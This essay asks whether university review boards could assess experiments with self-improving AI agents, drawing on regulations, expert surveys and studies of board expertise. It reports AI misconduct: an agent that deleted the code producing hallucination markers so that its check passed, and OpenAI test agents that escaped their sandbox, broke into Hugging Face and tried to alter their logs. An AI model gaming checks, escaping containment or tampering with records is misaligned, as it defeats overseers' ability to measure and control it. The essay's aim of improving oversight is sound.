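# Can university ethics committees judge the risks of self-improving AI? Expertise, consistency and capture

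## University review boards and self-improving agents

A review board is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. In the United States it is called an institutional review board (IRB), and in many other countries a research ethics committee (REC). These committees have had the power to refuse research since the 1960s, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), a British study of ethics review for AI and data science, and their principles grew out of medical experiments. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, counts about 2,300 American boards overseen by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Most are at universities.

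Some proposals would extend the work of university review boards to experiments with self-improving agents. These are AI systems that change their own code, instructions or training, test the result and keep the changes that score better. How well the boards would judge such experiments must largely be inferred, because most studies of review boards deal with medical and social research. The nearest evidence from AI comes from computing conferences, which review papers after the work is finished.

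### What a board does with a proposal

The American rules are in one regulation, the Common Rule, which covers human-subjects research conducted, funded or regulated by participating federal agencies. It was still in the federal code in July 2026, according to *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the code.

*IRB membership* (2020), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a review board to have at least five members with varying backgrounds. At least one must have mainly scientific concerns, at least one must have mainly nonscientific concerns, and at least one must have no tie to the institution, personally or through close family. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may not take part in its review except to supply information. The board may consult an outside expert on a proposal, but that expert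 cannot vote. The rule requires expertise in research "commonly conducted by the institution", so a university where few people build AI agents could meet it with, for example, a cardiologist as the required scientist and no member who builds agents.

A researcher applies by describing who takes part in the study, what happens to them and what could go wrong. Some studies are exempt. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) lists the categories, which include surveys that record no identities and harmless tasks that participants agree to, such as solving puzzles. The regulation does not specify who at the university decides whether a study is exempt.

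Other studies qualify for expedited review, in which the chair or one or more experienced members decide without a meeting. It covers minor changes to approved studies and listed types of research that pose no more than minimal risk. Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people encounter in daily life or in a routine examination. Expedited reviewers can approve a study or require changes, but they cannot reject it.

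Everything else goes to a full meeting. A majority of the members must attend, including at least one nonscientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. On a board of five, this means three members can hold a meeting and two of them can approve a study. The board can also require changes or reject the study, but if it rejects the study it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. After approval, the researcher must bring any proposed change to the board before making it, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard. Studies that needed a full meeting normally get another review at least once a year.

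To approve a study, the board must find, among other things, that risks to subjects are as low as sound design allows and reasonable in relation to the benefits and the expected knowledge, that the selection of subjects is fair, and that the researcher will obtain consent. Harm to bystanders has no obvious place in these criteria, although boards must have procedures for reporting unanticipated problems "involving risks to subjects or others" once a study is running. Under the same rules, boards "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A member's fear that publishing a better method of self-improvement will speed up a dangerous race falls under this exclusion. An agent's escape from its test machine during the experiment does not, because nobody has applied any knowledge yet, but the approval criteria still don't cover the escape unless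 it harms a research subject.

All of this applies only to research on human subjects. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person whom an investigator studies by intervening or interacting with them, or by using their identifiable private information or biological samples. An experiment in which an agent rewrites its own code and takes programming tests has no human subjects, so it may never reach a board.

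A federal department head could change that for work the department funds, because the rule allows department heads to extend some or all of its requirements to research outside its normal scope. The question here is how well the committee would judge such an experiment if someone asked it to.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a good candidate for the exercise, a system built at the University of British Columbia (UBC), the Vector Institute in Toronto and the company Sakana AI. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin version tests its rewrites instead.

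The run starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, inside a Python program that gives it tools for running commands and for viewing and editing files. The agent may change that program, including its tools, its prompts and the order of its steps. It may not change the model's weights or the outer procedure that picks agents for modification and stores the results.

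In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked, those that already have many working offspring are less likely, and every agent has some chance. The parent processes the logs of its own past tests, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code, producing a new version of the agent called a child.

The child then takes programming tests. The main set is SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source Python projects. The first 10 tasks check that the child can still edit code at all. If it passes, it gets 50 more. Because testing is expensive, it gets a further 140 only if it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive.

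The system keeps a broader range of agents than the definition of a self-improving agent might suggest. Any child that runs and can still edit a codebase enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. In the SWE-bench run, the best agent's ancestry includes two drops in score, so a procedure that kept only improvements would have ended that lineage before it produced the best agent.

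After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks it attempted, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the figure rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from mundane changes: viewing a file by line range, replacing a single string instead of overwriting the whole file, and making several attempts and having a model pick the best. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the modifications, the gains tapered off quickly. This suggests that self-modification accounted for some of the improvement, though far from all of it, since the language model never changed.

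Zhang and colleagues report several safety measures. They ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with strict time limits and restricted network access. They limited the task to programming benchmarks, monitored scores and code changes, recorded every modification so that they could roll back, and did not deploy the resulting agents in real software projects. They found no evidence of harmful behaviour, but write that scaled-up versions of the work could be unsafe. Their ethics statement lists IRB approval as "not required" because the work involved no human subjects.

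A board that read the paper closely would still have questions. The abstract lists human oversight among the precautions, but an appendix explains that the system evaluates proposed modifications "without any human intervention", so oversight here seems to mean watching the run and being able to inspect it afterwards. The safety section confines the agent to its own codebase, but the ethics statement adds "evaluation harnesses", the programs that administer and score the tests. That may be loose wording, but if it is accurate, the agent could reach the programs that graded it. The duty to bring changes back to the board is also hard to apply, because it is unclear whether the researchers made 80 changes to the study or none. A board could hardly meet 80 times in two weeks, so it would have to approve the rule by which the agent changes instead of each change.

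One side experiment is more instructive than the main one. The language model sometimes produced text that looked like the record of a tool call, including passing test results, when it had called no tool. The researchers asked the system to reduce these hallucinations. They added special markers to the log wherever a real tool call occurred. A checking function, hidden from the agent, then searched the model's plain text for those markers, because a marker there meant the model had imitated a tool call. One agent reached 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, such as stripping out fake tool results. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, against explicit instructions, so the checking function detected no hallucinations even though the model still produced them.

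Nobody was harmed, and nothing left the sandbox. But containing an agent and measuring it accurately are separate safeguards, and in this case only the containment worked. Zhang and colleagues caught the trick by reading the code, and they report that such tricks were more frequent when the agent could see the checking functions.

Other self-improving systems lack some of the limits that a board might rely on here. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept part of its self-modification procedure fixed, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which that procedure can be edited. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, includes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a task. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that research ethics committees traditionally assess a project once, before it begins. With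 these systems, less of what a committee assessed may remain by the end of the project.

Industry has gone much further than two-week university runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May, and that the share of the company's research and development that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in the year to 26% in August. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and staff of Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the paper. It also notes that current systems still cheat on tasks and misreport their work, and describes how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to take security tests in isolation from one another, coordinated, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts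 AI models. At universities, UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (March 2026) describes a system that takes a computing study from idea to finished paper. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a conference workshop, in an experiment that did have ethics approval because it involved human referees.

### Four separate questions

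Complaints about ethics review are often made together. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists committees' lack of AI expertise, differing standards between institutions, and researchers' habit of seeing committees as compliance bodies. It drew on the literature, workshops with 42 people from AI and data science institutions, and eight interviews. Each complaint could be true without the others, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

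To judge the risks of the Darwin Gödel Machine, reviewers would need to know at least what a sandbox does and does not stop, and how an agent can raise its score without doing the task. Nobody yet knows some of what a reviewer would ideally know, and experts disagree about where self-improvement leads.

Consistency is the degree to which different committees, or one committee at different times, decide similar cases the same way. Researchers can study it fairly easily by sending the same proposal to many boards and comparing the decisions. Accuracy, the degree to which a committee's decisions match the real risk, is much harder to study because it requires an independent measure of that risk. Committees can agree and still be wrong, but if two boards reach opposite verdicts on the same experiment under the same standard, at least one of them is wrong.

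A review board lacks independence if it has been captured, meaning that it serves the interests of those it reviews, or of its host institution, instead of those it should protect. University boards can be suspected of capture because most of their members may work for the institution whose grants and reputation depend on the research. The Common Rule tries to prevent this by requiring an unaffiliated member and excluding members with a conflict of interest, but one outsider on a board of five can easily be outvoted.

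Review may also amount to box-ticking, which means meeting its formal requirements without the thought or the changes they were meant to bring about. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem*, GAO concluded in 2023 that the two US federal agencies that oversee IRBs had never assessed how effective the boards are. SACHRP, the committee that advises HHS on research with human subjects, responded with suggestions for measuring effectiveness and conceded that it might lack the expertise for definitive answers.

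Suppose three universities receive the hallucination experiment. All three boards approve it because the sandbox is sound, and no member has any stake in the result. The boards are consistent and free of capture, but they misjudge how far anyone can trust the score because nobody asked whether the agent could delete the markers. At a fourth university, a board member who builds such agents sees immediately that it could. The board demands a remedy, but the researchers respond by adding a paragraph promising to be vigilant and running the same code.

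## What a reviewer must know, and whether experts agree

Suppose a university group wants to go a little further than the Darwin Gödel Machine. It plans to build a coding agent on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. For two weeks the agent will rewrite its own tools, test each version on programming tasks and keep those that score better. It can execute any code it writes, and it has limited internet access to install software packages. The group will publish the best agent at the end. According to the application, the agent runs in an isolated environment and a researcher will monitor it.

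A reviewer who takes this application seriously has five questions to answer.

| Question | What the reviewer would have to find out | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| How capable is the base model? | What it can do with good tools and weakened safety training, especially in finding and exploiting software flaws | Machine learning, in particular the testing of models and agents |
| What can the agent reach? | Every network route, password, shared disk and neighbouring machine within its range | Computer security, and familiarity with the university's own network |
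| Does the isolation hold? | Whether anyone has tried to break out, and what happens if one barrier fails | Security testing |
| What stops the run? | Who watches, which events trigger a halt, and whether the agent could interfere with the logs or the switch | Security operations, and knowledge of how agents evade monitoring |
| What does the group release? | What a stranger could do with the finished agent and more computing power | Misuse of AI, and some view of where the technology is heading |

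The open-weight model makes capability harder to judge. A company that sells access to a model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close an account. No company can do this for a downloaded model, and the group can retrain it to refuse less. A test before the run also goes out of date quickly, because better tools alone can more than double an agent's score, as they did for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The reviewer can't assume that an open model is weak, either. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months.

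The reviewer also needs to know how the model behaves when it could gain by cheating. Gold (2026) reports in the CNN article *What went wrong* that every frontier model the UK's AI Security Institute had recently tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CNN that models consider the consequences of their actions only if someone has trained them to.

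Machine learning expertise, the ability to build, train and evaluate AI models, is enough to answer the question about the base model and helps with the monitoring. Most of the rest requires risk expertise, which is knowledge of how an AI experiment could cause harm and how well safeguards work. A person can have plenty of machine learning expertise without having risk expertise.

### Checking a claim of isolation

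Reviewers most need to check the application's claim that the environment is isolated. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off, and relied on a sandbox to contain them. Gold explains that the models still had very limited network access so that they could install software through a third-party program that OpenAI hosted internally. The agents found a flaw in that program that neither OpenAI nor the program's maker knew about, and used it to get online. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers, where they expected to find the answers to their test.

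The invented proposal has the same weak point for the same reason. A cautious reviewer might tell the group to close the internet connection and serve the packages from a machine on campus, but OpenAI's arrangement was already close to that.

Security advice after the incident was stricter. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos says that such a test should be run in an air-gapped environment, one with no internet connection. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told CNN that companies might have to send engineers to a data centre to plug in directly instead of working through the cloud. She also wanted a manual switch for cutting a model's network access. Someone could give this advice without knowing how to train a model.

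An air gap would hamper the research, however, because the group would have to load every package in advance, and an agent that invents its own tools will need packages that nobody foresaw. The reviewer would have to decide whether the danger justifies the harm to the research, which again depends on how capable the agent is.

The OpenAI case is one of several such incidents. According to Express Computer's *When the sandbox breaks*, OpenAI disclosed that the unreleased model involved had escaped internal sandboxes in earlier tests, though without attacking outside systems. Anthropic instructed one of its models to break out of a sandbox, and the model then emailed a researcher, which it should not have been able to do. Chan and colleagues also cite reports from Anthropic, on three real-world incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, and from the UK AI Security Institute, on unsanctioned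 behaviour by agents during cyber testing.

Most of these incidents came from hacking tests on some of the strongest models. A university's programming agent would have less reason to attack anything and probably less skill, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often it would escape. They are much better evidence that a competent team can be wrong about its own sandbox.

No reviewer could have identified the flaw in OpenAI's setup, since the program's own maker had not found it. But a reviewer with security training would assume that some barrier has an unknown flaw and ask what lies behind that barrier. They would ask, for example, whether there are credentials on the machine and whether the university's internal network trusts traffic from it.

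The same thinking applies to monitoring. Gold (2026), in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers*, reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and went to the police before it knew that the attacker was an OpenAI test. OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, so the group should keep its logs on a machine that the agent cannot write to. A promise that "a researcher will monitor it" is little evidence that anyone will be awake to do so at night, more than a week into a run. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at the same Georgetown centre as Ji, told IT Brew that there are too many such logs for any one person to read, and suggested having language models read them continuously.

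Gold contrasts this with biology, where researchers who handle dangerous viruses work under strict rules against leaks. No such rules exist for AI agents. This makes the agent experiment harder to review than a virus study, because the reviewer has to decide what an adequate standard would be instead of comparing the laboratory with a written one.

### Would machine learning professors fill the gap?

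A board could address this by adding machine learning professors, who could read the code, judge the base model and notice when an agent can edit the markers that expose its cheating. It is less clear whether they would also bring expertise in risk.

The closest evidence is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 people with training, work experience or publications in machine learning. Two-thirds were academic researchers. Respondents rated their familiarity with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

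Two of the safety concepts bear on the invented proposal. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than the people in charge. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 58% were in the same position with scalable oversight. Among academics the figures were higher, at 70% and 63%. (The survey's abstract states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the results show that 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or better.)

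By comparison, no academic was that unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. The gap is smaller for more specialised topics, as 44% of academics knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a family of statistical models. Part of the gap may therefore be ordinary specialisation.

About a third of the survey's respondents agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the others. A reviewer who believes AIs can always be turned off has little reason to ask whether an agent could interfere with the off switch. The survey can't show that learning about scalable oversight changes this belief, because people who already worry about AI may read more about it.

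Field's survey has other limitations. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded. People interested in safety may have been more likely to answer, in which case the survey understates unfamiliarity in the wider field, but sceptics with a point to make could have skewed the results the other way. Only 9% of respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field ran the project. Many people may also have learned what a sandbox is from the Hugging Face incident, which happened more than a year after the survey came out.

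More importantly, Field measured whether people said they knew eight terms, none of which concerns sandboxes, networks or access control. Knowing a term like instrumental convergence may not show whether a professor or safety researcher can set up a sound test environment or configure a firewall. The safety researchers in the sample were also somewhat less familiar with machine learning concepts than the other participants.

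The survey therefore suggests that machine learning expertise does not reliably come with knowledge of AI risk, but it did not test the practical knowledge of containment that the proposal calls for. A professor would help the board with the base model and the scores. Someone from the university's IT security office, as a member or an outside expert, might be more useful than a second professor for judging what the agent can reach and how well it is isolated. OpenAI had plenty of machine learning expertise and a security team when its sandbox failed, so no mix of specialists guarantees the right answer.

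A short briefing for existing members looks like a cheaper option. Field tested something similar. Respondents read one of four passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one a neutral news article, and then rated their beliefs again. Their opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the passages were not statistically significant. But the passages were about AI risk in general. A briefing on how to inspect an agent experiment might work better, since it would not need to change anyone's outlook.

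### What researchers expect from self-improvement

Suppose a university did assemble the right people. They might agree about the firewall and still disagree about what self-improvement leads to.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewers found seven participants through publications on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics (five of them PhD students), and five came from other firms and nonprofits.

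Twenty of the 25 interviewees placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Their most common reason was that it would speed up every other danger, and almost as many feared that regulation and human understanding would fall behind. Sixteen of the 25 interviewees expressed doubts about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better successors faster and faster without human help. At least 11 people therefore ranked the risk near the top while doubting its most dramatic form.

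Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path from today's coding tools to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. One PhD student, for example, doubted that current language models could come up with an idea that changes a field, partly because it is hard to tell in advance which ideas will. There were exceptions in both groups. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected gradual change that everyone could observe.

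Both sides had explanations for the split. People at the companies said they had watched the progress first-hand and seen earlier objections turn out to be false. They discussed self-improvement regularly, with their leaders' encouragement, while one of them associated academia with a fear of losing funding over the subject. Academics described a culture that treats criticism as a sign of competence, after decades in which AI failed to deliver what its promoters promised. One said that a researcher who raises such scenarios risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics added that companies answer to investors and gain from exaggerating. Some company participants said that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies, which could produce the split even if nobody changed their mind.

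A board can't resolve this by counting how many experts hold each view, because each side's account gives a reason to discount the other's testimony. The company researchers have seen more of the evidence, but they have more to gain from a dramatic interpretation of it. A university board would probably recruit academics, but those interviewed had often given the subject little thought. Academics' industry ties are a separate issue.

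The interviews are a poor guide to how common each view is. The sample was not random, and a search for people who write about self-improvement will miss those who think it isn't worth writing about. Severin Field alone developed the themes from the transcripts, so nobody could check whether a second reader would have found the same ones. Field and colleagues used the AI model Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts, including how seriously each participant took the risk. The interviews are also a year old, and the field changes quickly.

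They are more useful on the practical problem of how to write a rule for stopping. Participants disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete the line is, the looser its connection to the risk that motivated it. Another participant pointed out that even a compiler, which translates code for a machine, improves software in some sense, so a ban on self-improvement is hard to define.

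The university group would face the same problem on a small scale. It could easily check a rule such as "stop if the agent solves 60% of the tasks", but the threshold is arbitrary. Stopping when the agent becomes dangerous would target the right event, but nobody can check when that happens. The group could avoid much of this difficulty with a rule about the safeguards, such as halting the run whenever the agent contacts an address outside an approved list or touches a file outside its own folder, however capable it has become.

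### How far a larger panel agreed

In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds, and between rounds they see how the others rated and why, and may revise their own ratings. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. The experts considered 24 AI risks but gave detailed ratings only for those they said they knew about.

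Self-improvement was not one of the 24, and the closest was "dangerous capabilities", which includes skill at AI development and at self-proliferation (a system spreading copies of itself). Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and 12% if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. These figures cover AI worldwide, so a board can't use them to estimate the risk of a two-week experiment.

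The averages also hide a good deal of disagreement. The study's 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the higher figure describes uncertainty about the panel's average and is little guide to how far apart the individual experts were. Saeri and colleagues report that, even after three rounds of reading one another's reasons, the experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was. They disagreed more about risks without a historical record, such as dangerous capabilities and misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. In written comments on misalignment, some experts thought the risk implausible with current systems, while others thought it could turn catastrophic very quickly.

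Saeri and colleagues report consensus only on the questions of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. Consensus required at least 90% of ratings to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and a minimum share to fall exactly on the median. The methods section gives that share as more than 60%, but the supplement gives it as more than 50%. The researchers did not apply this test to severity, because the experts had given spreads of probability instead of single ratings. It would be wrong to cite the study as showing that experts agree on how severe these risks are.

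Consensus was also much more common at the extremes. The experts reached it in 81% of cases when the median rating for a group was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". Nobody in this study tested whether judgments of single experiments follow the same pattern. If they did, reviewers would agree about the harmless and the outrageous proposals and divide over those in between, such as the invented one.

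The panel has its own biases. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and these experts rated the risks they specialise in. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. Only nine of those who stated their type of employer (about 4%) worked at frontier AI companies, too few to show whether the split between companies and universities holds in a larger group.

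### What nobody can yet tell a board

Some of this disagreement may persist because the necessary measurements don't exist. Chan and colleagues describe what is missing, and their central unknown is whether research by AI systems would speed itself up or slow down.

They use a model from the economics of innovation. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. Then

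d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

where λ expresses how strongly extra labour speeds up research, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so *E* rises in step with *A*. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate of *A* proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is smaller, progress slows down. The ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research effort or *r*, therefore has a critical value of 1.

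Chan and colleagues take their numbers from Ho and Whitfill's analysis of three subfields of AI. The averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, imply that each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. The central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide, and two of the three extend below 1. If *r* were about 0.73, the low end of one interval, and β stayed the same, each doubling would take about a fifth longer than the last, and there would be no explosion.

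Other gaps make the estimate even less certain. Researchers don't know whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must, a shortage of computing power could stop the process. Researchers also lack data on which research tasks will resist automation, and direct evidence of how much the months spent training each new model would slow the process. They haven't settled how to measure software quality or define the start of an intelligence explosion. Much of the relevant data exists only inside the companies, so adding computer scientists to a university's board may not be enough for it to learn the value of *r*.

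### Can a board check the safeguards and leave the forecast alone?

One could reasonably reply that a committee reviewing a single experiment only has to check the safeguards, not forecast an intelligence explosion. For example, it can check whether the test machine holds a password for the university's network without knowing whether *r* is 0.7 or 1.9.

The scale of the experiment supports the reply. Chan and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research is fully automated and a single company has enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of researchers. One university group with a downloaded model and two weeks is working at a far smaller scale. People who disagree about the forecast can also agree on precautions. Almost all of the 25 interviewees favoured measures to increase transparency, whatever they thought of red lines. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments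 consider requiring isolated environments, such as air-gapped networks, for certain tests of automated research systems. That precaution makes sense for containing a capable agent even if an intelligence explosion never happens.

Checking safeguards is difficult too. It takes security knowledge that a medical board lacks and a machine learning professor may also lack. It also requires a more modest forecast, because the board has to choose safeguards before anyone knows what the agent will be able to do on day 14. An air gap would be excessive for an agent that can barely edit a file, while a firewall may be too little for one that can find new flaws in software. The board could reduce the guesswork by requiring the group to test the agent's hacking ability at intervals and to pause if that ability exceeds what the safeguards were designed for.

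The reply works least well for the release, because the group's sandbox protects nobody once the agent is public. The base model is open, so a stranger could download it, add the published tools and let the self-modification continue with more computing power and no sandbox. Whether this adds much danger depends on what such a person could already do without the group's help, and on how far further rounds of self-improvement would go. The disagreements among experts matter again here. An American board that followed the Common Rule might have to set the question aside as a long-range effect, but then someone else would need to answer it. A board free to consider it could approve the run and postpone the decision on release until the group can show what the finished agent does. The board could then replace part of the forecast with measurements, although somebody would still have to know how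 to interpret them.

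## Surveys of what review boards know

A board that lacks the knowledge to review an agent experiment can consult someone who has it. Serpico, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2022) surveyed boards across the United States to find out how often they do this, in *Institutional Review Board Use of Outside Experts*. Of the respondents, 55.4% reported that their institution's board uses outside experts. Of these, 95% did so less than once a month, but at least occasionally each year. The most common reason, given by 69.6% of respondents, was to get scientific expertise that no current member had.

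Only 18.4% of those contacted responded. If the survey had gone to 1,000 boards, 184 would have answered, and about 102 of those (55.4%) would have reported using outside experts. Depending on what the other 816 do, the true share could in principle be anywhere from 10% to 92%. Neither extreme is likely, but it is hard to tell whether 55.4% is too high or too low. Boards that consult experts had more reason to reply because they had more to report, which would make the figure too high. Overworked boards may have ignored the survey, and they might use experts more than other boards do, to fill gaps, or less, because arranging a consultation takes time.

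The answers still give some idea of how boards consult experts. Most boards that used experts (83.3%) found them by turning to someone they already knew. A medical board can easily find a kidney specialist this way, but a board that has never reviewed an AI agent may not know anyone who tests sandboxes. Almost all boards that had used experts (91.5%) thought the effect on review was positive, but they were rating a practice they had chosen themselves, and the survey did not measure whether their decisions improved.

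A board also has to notice that it needs help, and Serpico and colleagues list this among the questions that still need research. This is important for agents because a member who doesn't know how a sandbox can fail may read "the agent runs in an isolated environment" and think the matter is settled, so the board never consults an expert.

### Missing specialists at a medical school

Boards can lack expertise even in ordinary fields. In 2014, the University of Minnesota commissioned an outside inquiry into how it protected research subjects. Its faculty senate had asked for one after years of criticism over Dan Markingson, a psychiatric patient who killed himself in 2004 while enrolled in a drug trial there. The six reviewers included psychiatrists, lawyers and people who ran review boards elsewhere. *An External Review of the Protection of Human Research Participants at the University of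 Minnesota* (Donahue, Frumin and colleagues, 2015) describes "weak and often inadequately expert review of research" by the university's medical board.

The reviewers compared the board's members with its workload. The university listed 933 studies for the year to September 2014, about half of which came from eight departments or divisions of the medical school. Five of the eight had no specialist on the board: adult haematology, oncology and transplant (145 studies), cardiology (60), surgery (46), paediatric endocrinology (34) and neurology (31). That makes 316 studies. (The report's table describes them as studies that went to full meetings, but the reviewers later agreed with the university that "active in the IRB database" was more accurate.)

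The board had one specialist in psychiatry for 85 psychiatry studies. Between January and July 2014, he attended four of the 26 meetings that considered new studies. He also withdrew from four reviews to avoid a possible conflict of interest, and in three of those cases a staff member had to join the meeting to make a quorum. The board did not call in an outside psychiatrist to replace him, and the reviewers heard that it rarely consulted experts.

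A large medical school has plenty of cardiologists and surgeons, so the university had the expertise, but getting those experts to board meetings was difficult. The medical board drew on a pool of 37 people, and the average member attended about six of the 26 meetings. The university had also recently stopped paying most members, which Donahue and colleagues thought would make it harder to attract and keep qualified people.

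A university that recruits an AI specialist to its board could have the same trouble. If the specialist attends as rarely as the Minnesota psychiatrist did, the board will review most agent experiments without them. When they do attend, they may have to withdraw, because those at a university who understand self-improving agents are likely to work with the people who build them.

Minnesota was an unusual case because the inquiry followed a scandal. The reviewers also looked closely only at the medical board, not at the two that handle social and behavioural research. But their evidence is more direct than a survey's because they read minutes and study files instead of relying on boards' accounts of themselves.

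*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) gathered 38 studies of who sits on boards and what they know. Sixteen of the studies covered only the United States. Of the 21 that dealt with scientific expertise, a minority found that boards' expertise was too narrow for their work in general. Many more raised problems with fields that boards find hard or seldom see, including data science and other new technologies. The literature search dates from February 2022, so the review omits later research on the AI systems now in use.

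In some of the 38 studies, members with scientific expertise could dominate the discussion, while lay members tended to concentrate on the consent form and rely on the scientists for the rest. If a board adds a single AI expert, the other members may likewise adopt that person's view, including any mistakes about containment. Tumilty and colleagues found little evidence on what mix of members makes a board most effective.

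### What is known about boards and AI

Two publications from before the current generation of AI argue that review boards were unprepared for it. One of them, *Governing AI-driven health research* (Friesen and colleagues, 2021), examines whether American boards could adequately oversee health research that uses AI. It observes that people were turning to boards because they were a familiar model, examines the difficulties boards faced in universities and companies, and recommends ways of adapting them. The paper discusses how boards work as an institution, but it doesn't measure what any board's members know.

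The Ada Lovelace Institute reached a similar conclusion from interviews and from workshops held in May 2021. Some participants sat on research ethics committees and others were researchers working on AI ethics. The institute listed lack of resources, expertise and training first among six challenges for these committees, and noted that members are often unpaid volunteers without the time or training to review an application in full. This evidence supports the claim that "many" committees have this problem, but is not enough to estimate a percentage. It is also dated, because nobody in the workshops had to consider an agent that rewrites its own tools.

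For *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, Haule, Mloka and Aboud (2026) interviewed 15 members and 10 administrative staff of 10 health research ethics committees in Tanzania between October 2023 and June 2024. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered the committees' general work as well as AI. Ten of the 15 members had more than five years' experience. Five of the 15 were doctors, three were lawyers and only one was an information technologist.

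The interviewees thought general experience mattered less than the lack of technical knowledge about AI. They struggled to judge whether an algorithm was valid, and their procedures and training dealt mainly with conventional research. The head of one committee's office said staff could check that forms were complete, but that "assessing algorithmic fairness or bias is beyond our current capacity". Another called monitoring AI research after approval "nearly impossible with current resources".

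In the Tanzanian interviews, one office head reported frequently relying on external reviewers or technical advisers, which added to the administrative work, and another described backlogs when such reviewers were unavailable. In the American survey, by contrast, most boards that used experts did so only a few times a year. A committee that needs an outside reviewer for every AI study may have to wait for one each time.

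Haule and colleagues chose people with inside knowledge of the committees, and sometimes whoever was available, so their results can't show how common these problems are even within Tanzania. Fewer than ten of the country's 17 registered committees consistently operate at full capacity, and shortages of money and staff made all of their work harder. A rich university would have fewer of those shortages, but its board could still have no one who understands the software.

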